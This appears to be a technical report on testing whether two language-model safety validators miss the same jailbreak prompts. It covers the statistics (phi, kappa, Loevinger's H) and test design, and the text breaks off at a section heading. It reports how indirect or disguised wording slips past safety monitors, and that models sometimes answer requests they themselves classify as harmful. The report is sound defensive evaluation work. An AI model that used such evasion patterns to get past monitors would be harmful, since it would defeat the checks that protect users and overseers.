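# Measuring whether two language-model validators fail independently

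## Why two validators are used, and what independent failure means

A large language model is a program that learns to interpret and produce language from a vast body of text. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a jailbreak roughly as a prompt written to get past a system's safeguards and obtain harmful content. Many jailbreaks put the request inside a story or role-play. Others come from automated searches that repeatedly reword a prompt until the model complies.

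Refusal training stops many of these attempts, but not all of them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that, by developers' own figures, attackers given ten tries at a prompt injection (an input built to circumvent a model's safeguards) still succeeded about half the time against models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The research organisation FAR.AI later tested safeguards against weapons-related misuse and offensive hacking for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and found that some systems resisted the families of jailbreak it tried while others had numerous vulnerabilities.

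Developers therefore put checks around the model. A validator is a model or a fixed rule that inspects an input, an output or a proposed action and approves it, flags it or passes it to a human. It may be a list of text patterns, a small dedicated classifier, or a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a judge. AI agents can delete a database or publish a password in a single step. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes a common arrangement for agents of a layer of pattern-matching rules, one or more language-model judges, and sometimes a human reviewer at the end.

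A validator can approve something it should have flagged, which is a miss, or flag something harmless, which is a false alarm. In this report, "failure" means a miss unless otherwise stated, and a validator's failure rate is the share of test prompts on which it misses.

The usual response to misses is to add a second validator. Engineers call this strategy defence in depth, and often draw it as slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as "multiple layers of independent safeguards", which makes independence part of the definition, although a developer would need to check for it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) observe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that people who stack detectors rarely state their reasoning, and summarize it as "if one detector misses, another may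 catch."

### From two verdicts to one

When two validators disagree, the developer needs a rule for whether the input passes. Under the strict rule, an input passes only if both approve. A harmful input then gets through only when both validators miss it, but a false alarm from either one stops a harmless input. Under the lenient rule, one approval is enough, so a miss by either validator lets a harmful input through, and a harmless input is stopped only if both raise false alarms. Watts and Sokol generalize these rules in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. In their system, *n* language-model checkers vote on a chatbot's answer, which goes out once at least *k* of them approve. Setting *k* to *n* gives the strict rule, and setting it to 1 gives the lenient one.

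A developer who adds a second validator for safety normally has the strict rule in mind, and the case for that rule rests on multiplying the validators' miss rates. Suppose validators A and B each miss 5% of jailbreak prompts. Out of 10,000 such prompts, A approves 500. B should approve 5% of those, or 25, so the pair together should miss 0.25% of the prompts (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). Adding a second validator no better than the first therefore appears to cut the miss rate by a factor of twenty.

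The same arithmetic gives each rule's false alarm rate. If each validator also flags 5% of harmless inputs, and the validators make both kinds of error independently, the two rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Harmful inputs that pass | Harmless inputs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: both must approve | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Lenient: one approval is enough | 9.75% | 0.25% |

The theoretical gains grow quickly as layers are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. Although each of the ten is less reliable than the single technique, all ten fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent.

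The weak step in the two-validator example is the claim that B will approve 25 of the 500 prompts that A let through. B's 5% miss rate is an average over all 10,000 prompts, and those 500 are not a random sample, because A has already failed on each of them. If what makes A fail also tends to make B fail, B's miss rate on those 500 is higher than 5%, and B's overall score can't be used to work out how much higher. Dung and Mai also work out the extreme case. If their ten techniques always fail on the same occasions, the chance of total failure stays at 10%, and nine of the ten techniques add no protection.

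### What independence means

The multiplication is valid only if the two validators fail independently. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. For validators, this means that B's failure rate on the prompts A misses equals B's failure rate on all prompts. Equivalently, the joint failure rate, which is the share of prompts that both miss, equals pA × pB, where pA and pB are the validators' separate failure rates. For yes-or-no events like these, independence is equivalent to zero correlation, so a correlation coefficient can be used to test for it.

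The separate failure rates don't determine the joint rate. If pA and pB are both 5%, the joint rate can range from 0%, if the two validators never miss the same prompt, to 5%, if they always do. Independent failures would give a joint rate of 0.25%, close to the favourable end of that range.

Suppose B approves 300 of the 500 prompts that A missed. The joint failure rate is then 3%, twelve times the 0.25% calculated by multiplying the two validators' failure rates. B has still stopped 200 jailbreaks that A would have let through. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the general point that correlation shrinks the gain from a second layer without removing it. A developer who finds dependence therefore knows that the 0.25% was wrong, but can't yet conclude that the second validator is a waste of money.

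Overlap has the opposite effect under the lenient rule. When most of each validator's misses are on the same prompts, fewer distinct prompts get through, so a joint miss rate of 3% lowers the leak rate from 9.75% to 7%. Overlapping false alarms also help under the strict rule, because they stop fewer harmless inputs in total.

Two validators can often agree even when their errors are independent, because both are usually right. Suppose half of all prompts are harmful, and each validator errs on 5% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, with fully independent errors. Each validator then flags half of the prompts. If their verdicts were independent, both would flag the same prompt about 25% of the time, but they do so about 45% of the time. In *Independent Opinions?*, a philosophical analysis of juries and voting, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) ask whether opinions are independent once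 the truth is fixed. Competent jurors tend to agree because the facts of the case influence them all, and that agreement is not a defect. For validators, fixing the truth means looking for shared misses among harmful prompts only, and for shared false alarms among harmless prompts only.

Whether two validators fail independently also depends on the collection of prompts. A pair could fail independently on role-play jailbreaks but have nearly the same failures on requests in a rare language, so a figure measured on one collection may not apply to the other.

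### Separate vendors, separate roles, no contact

In everyday speech, "independent" describes an arrangement, such as two auditors working for different firms and not conferring. Developers apply this sense of the word to models, and take certain design features as assurance that the models' failures will be statistically independent.

Buying the two models from different companies is the most common of these. This protects against an outage at one company, but the models may still have much in common, because companies train on much of the same public text and one company's model may have learned from another's. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Outsiders may not be able to see such links. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the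 same wrong answer on 99.87% of the benchmark questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any direct relationship between the two models.

Other developers give the validators different jobs. In *I Made Two AI Models Fight Each Other*, a small experiment from June 2026, a programmer who writes as HARD IN SOFT OUT used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as a "factual" validator and Google's Gemma 4 31B as a "structural" one. The two still tended to fail on the same prompts. Such a role is usually a few lines of instructions that the developer puts before the input. The instructions change the question and may well change some answers, but the model still has whatever gaps its training left.

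Two validators can make correlated errors even if neither sees the other's verdict and so cannot copy it. Dietrich and Spiekermann call opinions causally dependent if one influences another, and probabilistically dependent if they are correlated. Opinions can be correlated without influencing each other when they have a common cause. In their example, sunny weather inclines every juror towards leniency, so the jurors' errors are correlated even though they haven't spoken to each other.

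Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1980s, some safety-critical systems ran several versions of a program, each written by a different programmer, on the theory that separate programmers would make separate mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities wrote the same missile-defence program from one specification, under instructions not to discuss it, and in 1984 the researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. Four of the programmers had made the same subtle error in comparing angles, and the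 shared faults that the researchers examined appeared in programs from both universities.

Copies of a single model show this most clearly. Watts and Sokol use identical copies as checkers, which vote separately and with some randomness. In one task, users pressed a chatbot to accept a wrong answer to a maths problem, and without checks it gave in 62% of the time. If all bad answers are assumed equally likely to win approval, the calculated cost of reducing the failure rate to one in a trillion is about 50 times that of running no checks. But some bad answers win approval far more often than others, whichever copy checks them. When the calculation gives each answer its own approval rate, reaching the same target costs about 109 times as much as running no checks, even though the copies still vote separately.

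### Where shared failures could come from

Two models that learned from the same public text may both have seen few examples of the same rare disguises, so an unusual phrasing could slip past both. Safety training could also produce shared failures. Developers teach models to refuse partly by rewarding responses that human raters prefer. If the examples used in that training feature the same famous attacks, two models will learn to recognise those attacks and may share a weakness to whatever the examples leave out. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests overlapping data, similar architecture and convergent feedback training as reasons why models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google err on the same forecasting questions. HARD IN SOFT OUT gives much the same list for jailbreaks. These explanations are plausible, but neither source isolates any one of them as the cause.

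Validators with nothing in common could still fail together, because some prompts are hard for every model. For example, a harmful request in entirely innocent wording gives any validator little evidence of harm. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment named strikingly similar parts of the problem as difficult. Errors in the test can also make validators appear to fail together. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible reason why models from different companies gave the same wrong answers. If a harmless prompt is mislabeled "harmful", two validators that correctly judge it harmless will both be marked wrong.

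When two validators miss the same jailbreak in a set of prompts, the miss counts toward their joint failure rate on that set whatever the reason, but the reason matters when choosing a remedy. If shared training caused the miss, replacing one of the models with a different kind of validator may help. A replacement won't help with a prompt that defeats every validator.

### Checking a particular pair

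To measure how far two validators depart from independence, a developer tests both on the same set of jailbreak prompts, with a clear rule for what counts as a miss. The developer then counts the prompts that both validators caught, that only A missed, that only B missed, and that both missed. These four counts are used to calculate measures of dependence, chiefly the phi coefficient (a correlation for yes-or-no outcomes) and Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce), and to estimate how much protection the second validator adds. A few dozen prompts can give a misleading result, so the developer needs to calculate a margin of error before drawing conclusions. If dependence remains, the developer next estimates how much of it comes from prompts that are hard for any validator. The developer needs to know this before deciding whether to keep the pair, replace one validator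 or spend the money on another kind of safeguard.

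## Designing the shared test: prompts, verdicts and labels

The four counts depend on decisions the developer makes before the test: what to treat as a failure, what to give each model, how to score an answer that is neither yes nor no, and who labels the results. These decisions can change how independent two validators look, so the developer should write them down before seeing any results.

### Obeying a jailbreak and failing to detect one

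The June 2026 experiment by HARD IN SOFT OUT is a small, cheap version of the shared test. The programmer sent the same 50 prompts in separate calls to Llama 3.1 8B, through the hosting company Groq, and Gemma 4 31B, through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other hosts. Temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, was 0. The programmer's follow-up post, *I Made One AI Attack Another. The Correlation Went Negative*, lists five kinds of prompt in the set: jailbreak, injection, persuasive, leak and multi-turn.

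HARD IN SOFT OUT describes the models as jailbreak detectors, but its "vulnerability rate" is the share of prompts a model complied with (half for Llama). Complying with a jailbreak is different from failing to detect one, because a model can comply with a request that it would label harmful if asked to classify it, and can refuse one that it would label harmless. Compliance would still be a convenient substitute for failed detection if the two nearly always occurred together.

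*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides the best evidence that they tend to go together. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same intent. The main target was Gemma-4-31B-IT, the same family and size as the Gemma in the June experiment. It complied at least once in eight attempts with 340 of the indirect requests, but with only 12 of the blunt ones. Karne then tested seven monitors on the requests, including four text classifiers, and every one caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. On the indirect wording, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. The gap was much smaller for gpt-oss-safeguard, which flagged 63% of the refused requests and 55% of the answered ones.

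Refusal by one model therefore predicts detection by another, but not reliably enough to substitute for it on individual prompts. A third classifier, WildGuard, caught 63% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused and 47% of those that Gemma answered.

A single model can also classify a prompt as harmful and still answer it. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, asked general-purpose models to classify prompts as harmful or benign, and separately to answer the same prompts. Models often answered prompts that they had correctly classified as harmful. The rate reached 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and exceeded 50% for Mistral Large, though both models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates may be out of date. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a plausible mechanism in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found that three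 open models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions in their internal activations, and that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely in place. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the other model in the June experiment, the two directions diverge most in the late layers.

A model might obey a jailbreak of that kind as a chatbot but detect it as a validator. But Karne found that soft wording lowers the harmfulness signal too, so the model is likely to fail in both roles. Because the relation between compliance and detection varies with the type of attack, no fixed formula converts compliance rates into miss rates.

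A test of validators should therefore ask each model for a verdict, using the instructions it will have in deployment. If one of the two layers is a chatbot whose refusals the developer relies on, compliance is the right event to count for that layer. A joint failure is then a harmful request that the guard passes and the chatbot answers, which is what Karne counted. The June experiment scored compliance for both models, so it measures how far the safety training of two chatbots fails on the same prompts. It is only indirect evidence of how the same models would perform as detectors.

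### The same prompt and the same question

In the follow-up experiment, Llama answered each prompt as before, but Gemma was given Llama's response and the verdict on it, and was told to attack the verdict and find three reasons it might be wrong. The correlation between the two columns of results fell from +0.42 to −0.80, and HARD IN SOFT OUT concluded that the pair had achieved "true functional independence".

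Independent failures would give a correlation near 0, not −0.80. A bigger problem is that Gemma's column no longer records whether Gemma missed the jailbreak, because a model told to object will tend to object whether the verdict was right or wrong. In the extreme case, a program that reversed each of Llama's verdicts would have a correlation of −1 with Llama and add no information. A critic may still make a good second layer. The developer can test this by having the critic end with a decision to stop or pass the prompt, then scoring that decision against whether the prompt was actually a jailbreak.

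If the deployed validators have different roles, the test should keep their different instructions, provided that each validator decides whether to stop the same input. Both should also receive the same information about that input. Yang tested rules and language-model judges on proposed agent actions, and removed a human-written description from every case before the judges received it. In 126 of the 560 harmful cases, the description contained a word that gave the answer away. On one set of cases, a DeepSeek judge missed seven harmful actions without the descriptions and none with them. If only one validator in a pair had received the descriptions, differences between their verdicts could have come from the descriptions as well as from the models.

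Smaller differences in procedure can also change verdicts. Yang sent cases to the judges in batches of ten, then repeated a sample of about 100 per judge one at a time, and between 10% and 16% of the verdicts changed. Yang also found that the software running the judges was adding titles from the project's notes to their instructions. When Yang collected the verdicts again without the titles, few changed.

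### Harmful and harmless prompts

Misses and false alarms need separate tables because, under the strict rule, overlapping misses hurt while overlapping false alarms help. Yang measured misses on the 560 actions that the validators should have blocked and false alarms on 379 that they should have allowed. Yang excluded another 180 actions from both measurements because they deserved only a warning. Mariaccia and colleagues likewise kept borderline prompts out of their main score, because people disagree on the right answer.

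Combining missed harmful prompts and wrongly flagged harmless ones in one table can make independent errors look dependent, or hide real dependence. Suppose A is lenient, missing 25% of harmful prompts and flagging 5% of harmless ones, while B is strict, missing 5% and flagging 25%, and their errors are independent within each group. If the test contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, each validator errs on 15% of them. Multiplying those rates predicts that both will err on 2.25% of prompts, but they actually do so on 1.25%, so their errors appear negatively correlated. If both were strict, they would err together on 3.25%, and their errors would appear positively correlated. Both patterns come from the difference in each validator's error rates on harmful and harmless prompts, not from which jailbreaks fool them.

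The test needs harmless prompts even if the developer cares only about misses, because a validator that flags everything never misses. Many classifiers return a score instead of a yes or no, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which an input is flagged. Karne set each monitor's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and kept that cut-off for all the harmful requests. The monitors' misses could then be compared at the same false-alarm rate.

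This half of the test is too easy if it uses only ordinary prompts. One guard that Karne retrained flagged 0.8% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 9.4% of harmless prompts containing a violent word, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The harmless set should include some prompts of this second kind, and the developer should report the false alarm rate on them separately.

### Escalations and missing verdicts

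When a validator passes a case to a human, someone has to decide whether to score the result as a catch or a miss. The judges in Yang's study could answer "review", and one of them, identified in the study's records as GPT-5.5, did so on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. The other three each did so on between 2 and 17. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the harmful actions and was the most accurate judge if "review" counts as a catch, but it missed 9.8% and was an ordinary judge if "review" counts as a failure to stop the action.

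Yang lists five conclusions as reversing with the scoring rule, although in some of them only the size of an effect changed. When "review" counted as a catch, all five favoured the judge that escalated most. Under that rule, its failures were the least correlated with those of the other judges, but under the other rule it no longer stood out. Adding it to the other three judges appeared to catch 21 more harmful actions, but 8 of those were escalations.

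Counting an escalation as a catch makes sense if a human will read it and usually decide correctly. If nobody reads it, the validator hasn't stopped anything. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so he reported every result under both rules. A developer who knows how the deployed system handles escalations can choose one rule for the main analysis beforehand and report the result under the other rule beside it.

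The test also needs a rule for missing verdicts. Mariaccia and colleagues asked for a single digit, 0 or 1, and left Llama models out of their results because these failed to answer more than half the time. When Yang ran the judges on another research team's set of risky code snippets, a platform filter blocked every response from one judge on 40 cases. Yang excluded those cases from the statistics for that set and warned that the gaps weren't random. Dropping such cases can distort the comparison if the filter reacts to the most alarming content. It is safer to count a missing verdict as a catch if the deployed system stops an input whenever a validator gives no answer, and as a miss if the system lets the input through.

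### Who labels the results

If the developer already knows that a prompt is harmful, a script can score a validator's verdict on it. The developer only needs to check the prompt labels once. For one of the sets in Yang's study, an independent annotator relabelled 224 cases without seeing the original labels, and the project discarded the 31 cases where the two labels differed.

A free response, like those in the June experiment, needs a grader to decide whether the model complied. The grader is often another language model, and its errors affect the result. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated graders with human labels on 596 responses from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. One grader was a classifier trained for this task, and the others were small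 general-purpose models given a short set of instructions.

| Grader | Share of its "harmful" labels that people confirmed (precision) | Share of harmful responses it found (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% |

As the grader, Qwen2.5 7B would have missed about five in six successful jailbreaks. Gao didn't tune the instructions, so better wording might have improved the general-purpose models' results.

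In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 responses with human labels, four specialised graders did only slightly better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. One was the HarmBench classifier, which had agreed with people on 90% of Gao's items. The choice of responses probably explains much of the difference. People labelled only responses that another automated grader had already marked as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that are easy to grade. The near-chance result therefore applies to contested responses, and a grader's accuracy on a complete test should be higher.

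In the same data, a grader's accuracy also depended on which model had written the response. On harmful requests with no added disguise, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. This finding matters more when comparing two models, because a difference between their failure rates could come partly from the grader.

Using one grader for both models also adds its errors to both columns, and these errors can fall on the same kinds of prompt, which affects the measured correlation. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) sent 900 prompts to two models and had eight graders label the same responses. Among requests disguised as fiction, the reference grader found 26 compliant responses from one model and 15 from the other. Llama-3.1-8B, used as a grader, labelled none of them compliant. It mostly labelled compliant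 answers evasive, apparently because the fictional style resembled the description of evasion in its instructions. A developer relying on this grader would have recorded successes for both models on a type of attack that had worked against both.

Overall agreement may not reveal that a grader never uses a category. Llama-3.1-8B found no compliance in 900 responses from one of the models, while the reference grader found 128 cases. The two graders still agreed on 78% of the responses because most were clear refusals. Bin Safi recommends printing the number of responses that each grader assigns to each category, which is easy to do and makes an empty category obvious.

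Changing the grader can also change an attack's reported success rate. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) kept the grading instructions fixed and changed only the model that applied them, and the reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%. A majority vote among several automated graders offers limited protection, because graders share errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three graders with overall accuracies between 51% and 59% were right only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other graders got wrong.

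For a test of 50 prompts and two models, people can read all 100 responses. They need written rules for awkward cases and shouldn't know which model wrote which response. For example, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested instructions as compliance, and does the same for a story that contains the harmful details. It counts an answer on the same topic without the usable details as a refusal. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) treats disclaimers the same way. Automated grading needs human backup, because the language model that graded that study's 800 responses declined to label 34 of them, which then went to a person.

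Rules made after labelling begins can change the result. When asked how to steal card data, some models in Bin Safi's study explained how to protect it. Counting these answers as evasion instead of refusal raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points. Human labels can also be wrong. In an audit by Gao, two annotators disagreed on 5 of 80 responses, and in two of those cases an opening refusal misled one annotator about the harmful text that followed.

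If a test is too large for people to label in full, Gao recommends measuring the grader's precision and recall on a human-labelled sample of the same data. Multiplying the reported success rate by precision roughly corrects for harmless responses that the grader marked harmful. This adjusts only the total, but cross-tabulating two models' failures requires knowing which responses the grader got wrong. People should at least check the responses in the "both failed" cell and a random sample from the other three cells.

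### Recording which model answered

Requesting a model by name doesn't guarantee that it will answer every prompt. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges and recorded the version that the provider reported on each call. In 50 of the 112 batches, the answers came from Claude Opus 4.8, and in 36 of those 50 the version field was the only sign of the change. The substitutions affected 79% of the harmful cases in the hardest test set and 32% in an easier one, so an apparent difference between the sets could have been a difference between versions.

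Yang had planned to keep only the batches from the version that answered most often, assuming the version would rarely change. That plan would have left only 279 of the 560 harmful cases with verdicts from every layer, so Yang used all the batches for the main results and reported the smaller set as a check.

Versions of what looks like the same product can behave very differently. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run. But the version isn't the only thing to record. Sonnet 4.6 raised 76 false alarms on the 379 harmless actions in that run, but only 6 in an earlier run that its operator had recorded as the same version. The two runs differed in how the judges received the cases.

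Hosting can add further differences. *the name is not the model*, a forum post, compares two routes to a model through OpenRouter. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that wasn't in the recorded instructions, and none did on the other route. The post doesn't establish whether the model invented the rule or a hidden layer supplied it. A developer is therefore testing the whole served system. For each call, the developer should record the requested name, the reported version, the host, the full instructions, the settings, the time and the raw output. Requesting a dated version instead of a general name reduces the risk of a silent change, but the developer should still check which version came back.

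### Choosing prompts that both validators sometimes miss

The prompts should resemble those the validators will see in use, both in subject and in how harmful requests are disguised. Mariaccia and colleagues took 30 plain harmful requests from each of 11 categories, such as fraud and malware, and then disguised requests by changing the text (for example by encoding it), by placing it inside a story, or by having another model rewrite it. Sorting prompts by category and disguise shows which combinations are missing and can reveal imbalances. Of their disguised harmful prompts, 3,557 used stories and only 60 came from automated rewriting, so a simple average would have barely reflected results on the rewritten prompts. They gave the smaller groups extra weight in their score.

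If the validators will protect an existing service, its own traffic is the best guide to the right mix of prompts. Public benchmarks can substitute for that traffic, but the choice of benchmark affects the results. In Bin Safi's study, the same model, tested with the same attacks and grader, gave something other than a refusal to 58% of requests from one benchmark and 43% of those from another.

Another problem with public prompts is that a validator's developer may have used them for tuning. The rule-based layer in Yang's study missed about 6% of harmful actions in the set its developers had tuned it on, and 53% in an outside set covering types of action that the rules didn't target. New prompts, or new wordings of old ones, give a fairer test.

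Both validators must also fail on some of the prompts. If A catches everything, we cannot measure whether B fails more often when A fails, and the correlation is undefined. We also learn little from a test with very few misses. On 129 harmful actions in Yang's easiest set, no judge missed an action that the rules also missed. This was a good result for safety, but Yang could not tell from it which judge was best to pair with the rules.

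Keeping only the difficult prompts distorts the comparison if the developer chooses them by the validators' results. Suppose two validators each miss half of 100 prompts, independently. Both catch 25 prompts, both miss 25, and each is alone in missing another 25. If the developer discards the 25 that both caught, each validator has missed 50 of the remaining 75. Independence would now predict about 33 joint misses, but there are only 25. The correlation is −0.5, and the validators appear diverse only because the developer deleted prompts. Using only attacks already tuned against validator A causes a different problem, because A then fails on almost all of them by design.

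A better approach is to adjust the difficulty before collecting the final results, for example by changing how the requests are worded. Qwen3Guard, another of the classifiers that Karne tested, flagged 99% of the blunt requests but only 40% of the indirect versions. A developer can try several levels of difficulty on a separate pilot set, choose a mix that produces misses from both validators, and then draw new prompts from that mix for the real test, keeping all of them whatever the outcome. If the mix is harder than normal traffic, the failure rates will be higher than in use and the measured dependence may differ too, so the developer should report results separately for each level of difficulty.

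## The two-by-two table, phi and Cohen's kappa

Once each validator has a result on every prompt, the developer can reduce the test to four counts. The June 2026 experiment by HARD IN SOFT OUT is small enough to work through by hand. Here, Llama 3.1 8B is validator A and Gemma 4 31B is validator B. Because the experiment scored compliance, a failure means the model complied with the jailbreak, but the arithmetic is the same for misses.

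| | B resisted | B failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resisted | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| A failed | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Total | 32 | 18 | 50 |

From the totals, the failure rates are pA = 25/50 = 0.50 and pB = 18/50 = 0.36. If the two models failed independently, we would expect both to fail on 0.50 × 0.36 = 0.18 of the prompts, or 9 of the 50. Both failed on 14, a rate of 0.28. The difference of 0.10, or 5 prompts, is the beyond-chance co-failure.

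HARD IN SOFT OUT reports this figure as "+10%", which means ten percentage points. The 14 joint failures are 56% more than the 9 that independence predicts. The post attributes the extra ten points to correlated training, but the counts alone can't establish a cause.

Gemma failed on 14 of the 25 prompts that Llama failed on (56%), but on only 4 of the 25 that Llama resisted (16%). If the failures were independent, both rates would be close to Gemma's overall failure rate of 36%.

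### Why one number is enough

If A and B kept their failure rates but failed independently, we would expect 9 joint failures, 16 failures by A alone, 9 by B alone and 16 prompts that both resist. The actual counts are 14, 11, 4 and 21. Every cell differs by 5 because the totals are fixed, so each extra joint failure removes one prompt from "A only" and one from "B only" and adds one to "neither". A single number is therefore enough to describe the departure from independence.

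That number is also a covariance, a standard measure of how two variables move together. If each model's column records a failure as 1 and a success as 0, the covariance is the average of the product of the two columns minus the product of their averages. The two entries multiply to 1 only when both models fail, so the average of the product is the joint failure rate, 0.28, and the covariance is 0.28 − 0.50 × 0.36 = 0.10.

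If two yes-or-no variables have zero covariance, they are independent. Zero covariance means that the joint failure rate equals pA × pB, so A fails alone at a rate of pA − pA × pB, which is pA × (1 − pB), as independence requires. The other two cells follow in the same way. This does not hold for variables in general. For example, a score that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often has zero covariance with its own square, although the score completely determines the square. A developer who correlates the raw scores of two classifiers, instead of their final verdicts, therefore cannot conclude from a zero correlation that they are independent.

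### Phi and the joint failure rate

The size of a covariance depends heavily on how often the validators fail. Two validators that each fail on 5% of prompts can't have a covariance above 0.0475, even if they are identical copies. The phi coefficient adjusts for this by dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the two columns:

phi = (joint failure rate − pA × pB) / √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

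For the June counts, the denominator is 0.50 × 0.48 = 0.24, so phi is 0.10/0.24 = 0.417. Phi is the Pearson correlation applied to columns of 0s and 1s. It is often called the "Matthews correlation coefficient" in machine-learning papers, and Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, show that the two formulas are identical.

Rearranging the formula gives the joint failure rate:

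joint failure rate = pA × pB + phi × √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

With the June values, this is 0.18 + 0.417 × 0.24 = 0.28. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that the identity is exact for yes-or-no outcomes and requires no assumption about why the validators fail together.

The identity also shows that the same positive phi raises the joint failure rate by a larger factor when failures are rarer. If two validators each fail on half the prompts and have a phi of 0.417, they fail together on 35% of prompts, 1.4 times the 25% expected under independence. If each fails on 5%, the same phi gives a joint rate of 2.2%, nearly nine times the expected 0.25%.

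The two failure results must come from the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that deployed layers usually run in sequence, and that some alter the prompt or prepend text to it before it reaches the next layer. When that happens, the second validator judges a different input from the one in the test, and the measured phi no longer gives the joint failure rate of the deployed pair.

### Cohen's kappa

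Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort cases into categories. For validators, the developer can apply it to the columns of failures and successes. Llama and Gemma had the same result on 21 + 14 = 35 of the 50 prompts, an agreement rate of 0.70. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Independence predicts that both fail on 0.18 of the prompts and both resist on 0.50 × 0.64 = 0.32, for a total of 0.50. Kappa is the agreement above chance as a share of the most that was possible:

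kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Kappa (0.40) and phi (0.417) are close because they divide the same covariance by similar denominators. *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables* (Warrens, 2008) gives formulas for both in which the numerator is the covariance, apart from a constant. If the validators failed independently, A alone would fail at a rate of pA × (1 − pB) = 0.32, and B alone at a rate of pB × (1 − pA) = 0.18. Kappa divides the covariance by the ordinary average of these two rates, 0.25. Phi divides it by their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is 0.24.

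Phi and kappa are both zero exactly when the failures are independent. An ordinary average is never smaller than a geometric mean, so kappa is never further from zero than phi. The two averages are equal only when pA = pB, and then kappa and phi are equal too.

Researchers often attach verbal labels to kappa. Silveira and Siqueira reproduce three competing scales, on which a kappa of 0.40 is "moderate" or "intermediate to good" and 0.39 is "fair" or "poor". The labels were written for settings where agreement between raters is the goal. For two validators whose failures should not coincide, an "almost perfect" kappa is close to the worst possible result, so it is safer to report the number than the label.

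### Why neither measure could have reached 1

Gemma failed on 18 prompts and Llama on 25. Even if Llama had failed on all 18 of the prompts Gemma failed on, it would still have failed alone on 7. The joint failure rate would then be 0.36 and the covariance 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18. The highest possible phi for these failure rates is therefore 0.18/0.24 = 0.75, and the highest possible kappa is 0.18/0.25 = 0.72.

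Dividing each measure by its maximum gives 0.417/0.75 = 0.56 and 0.40/0.72 = 0.56. Warrens proves that these two ratios are always equal, and that a whole family of coefficients gives the same value when rescaled so that independence is 0 and the maximum is 1. Psychologists call this value Loevinger's H.

If the validators failed independently, Gemma would be expected to fail alone on 9 prompts, but it failed alone on 4. Gemma and Llama therefore failed together on 5 more prompts than expected, and H is 5/9, or 0.56. H would be 1 if the weaker validator failed on every prompt that the stronger one failed on. The pair would then stop nothing that the stronger validator wouldn't stop alone. The June pair is a little more than halfway between independence and that outcome.

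Cohen recommended dividing kappa by its maximum when judging how strong an agreement is, advice that Silveira and Siqueira say the literature has largely forgotten. In some settings there is a reason not to rescale because, as Warrens notes, two raters who use a category at different rates do disagree, and a measure of agreement may reasonably reflect that. For validators, though, pA and pB already show any difference in failure rates, and rescaled kappa more directly measures how far the failures overlap given those rates. The developer should still report raw kappa as well.

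The failure rates also limit how negative phi can be. If two validators each fail on 5% of prompts, phi can't be below about −0.05, because the joint failure rate can't fall below zero. Phi would be at that minimum if the two never failed together, but it would look like near-independence.

### Does phi remove the effect of failure rates?

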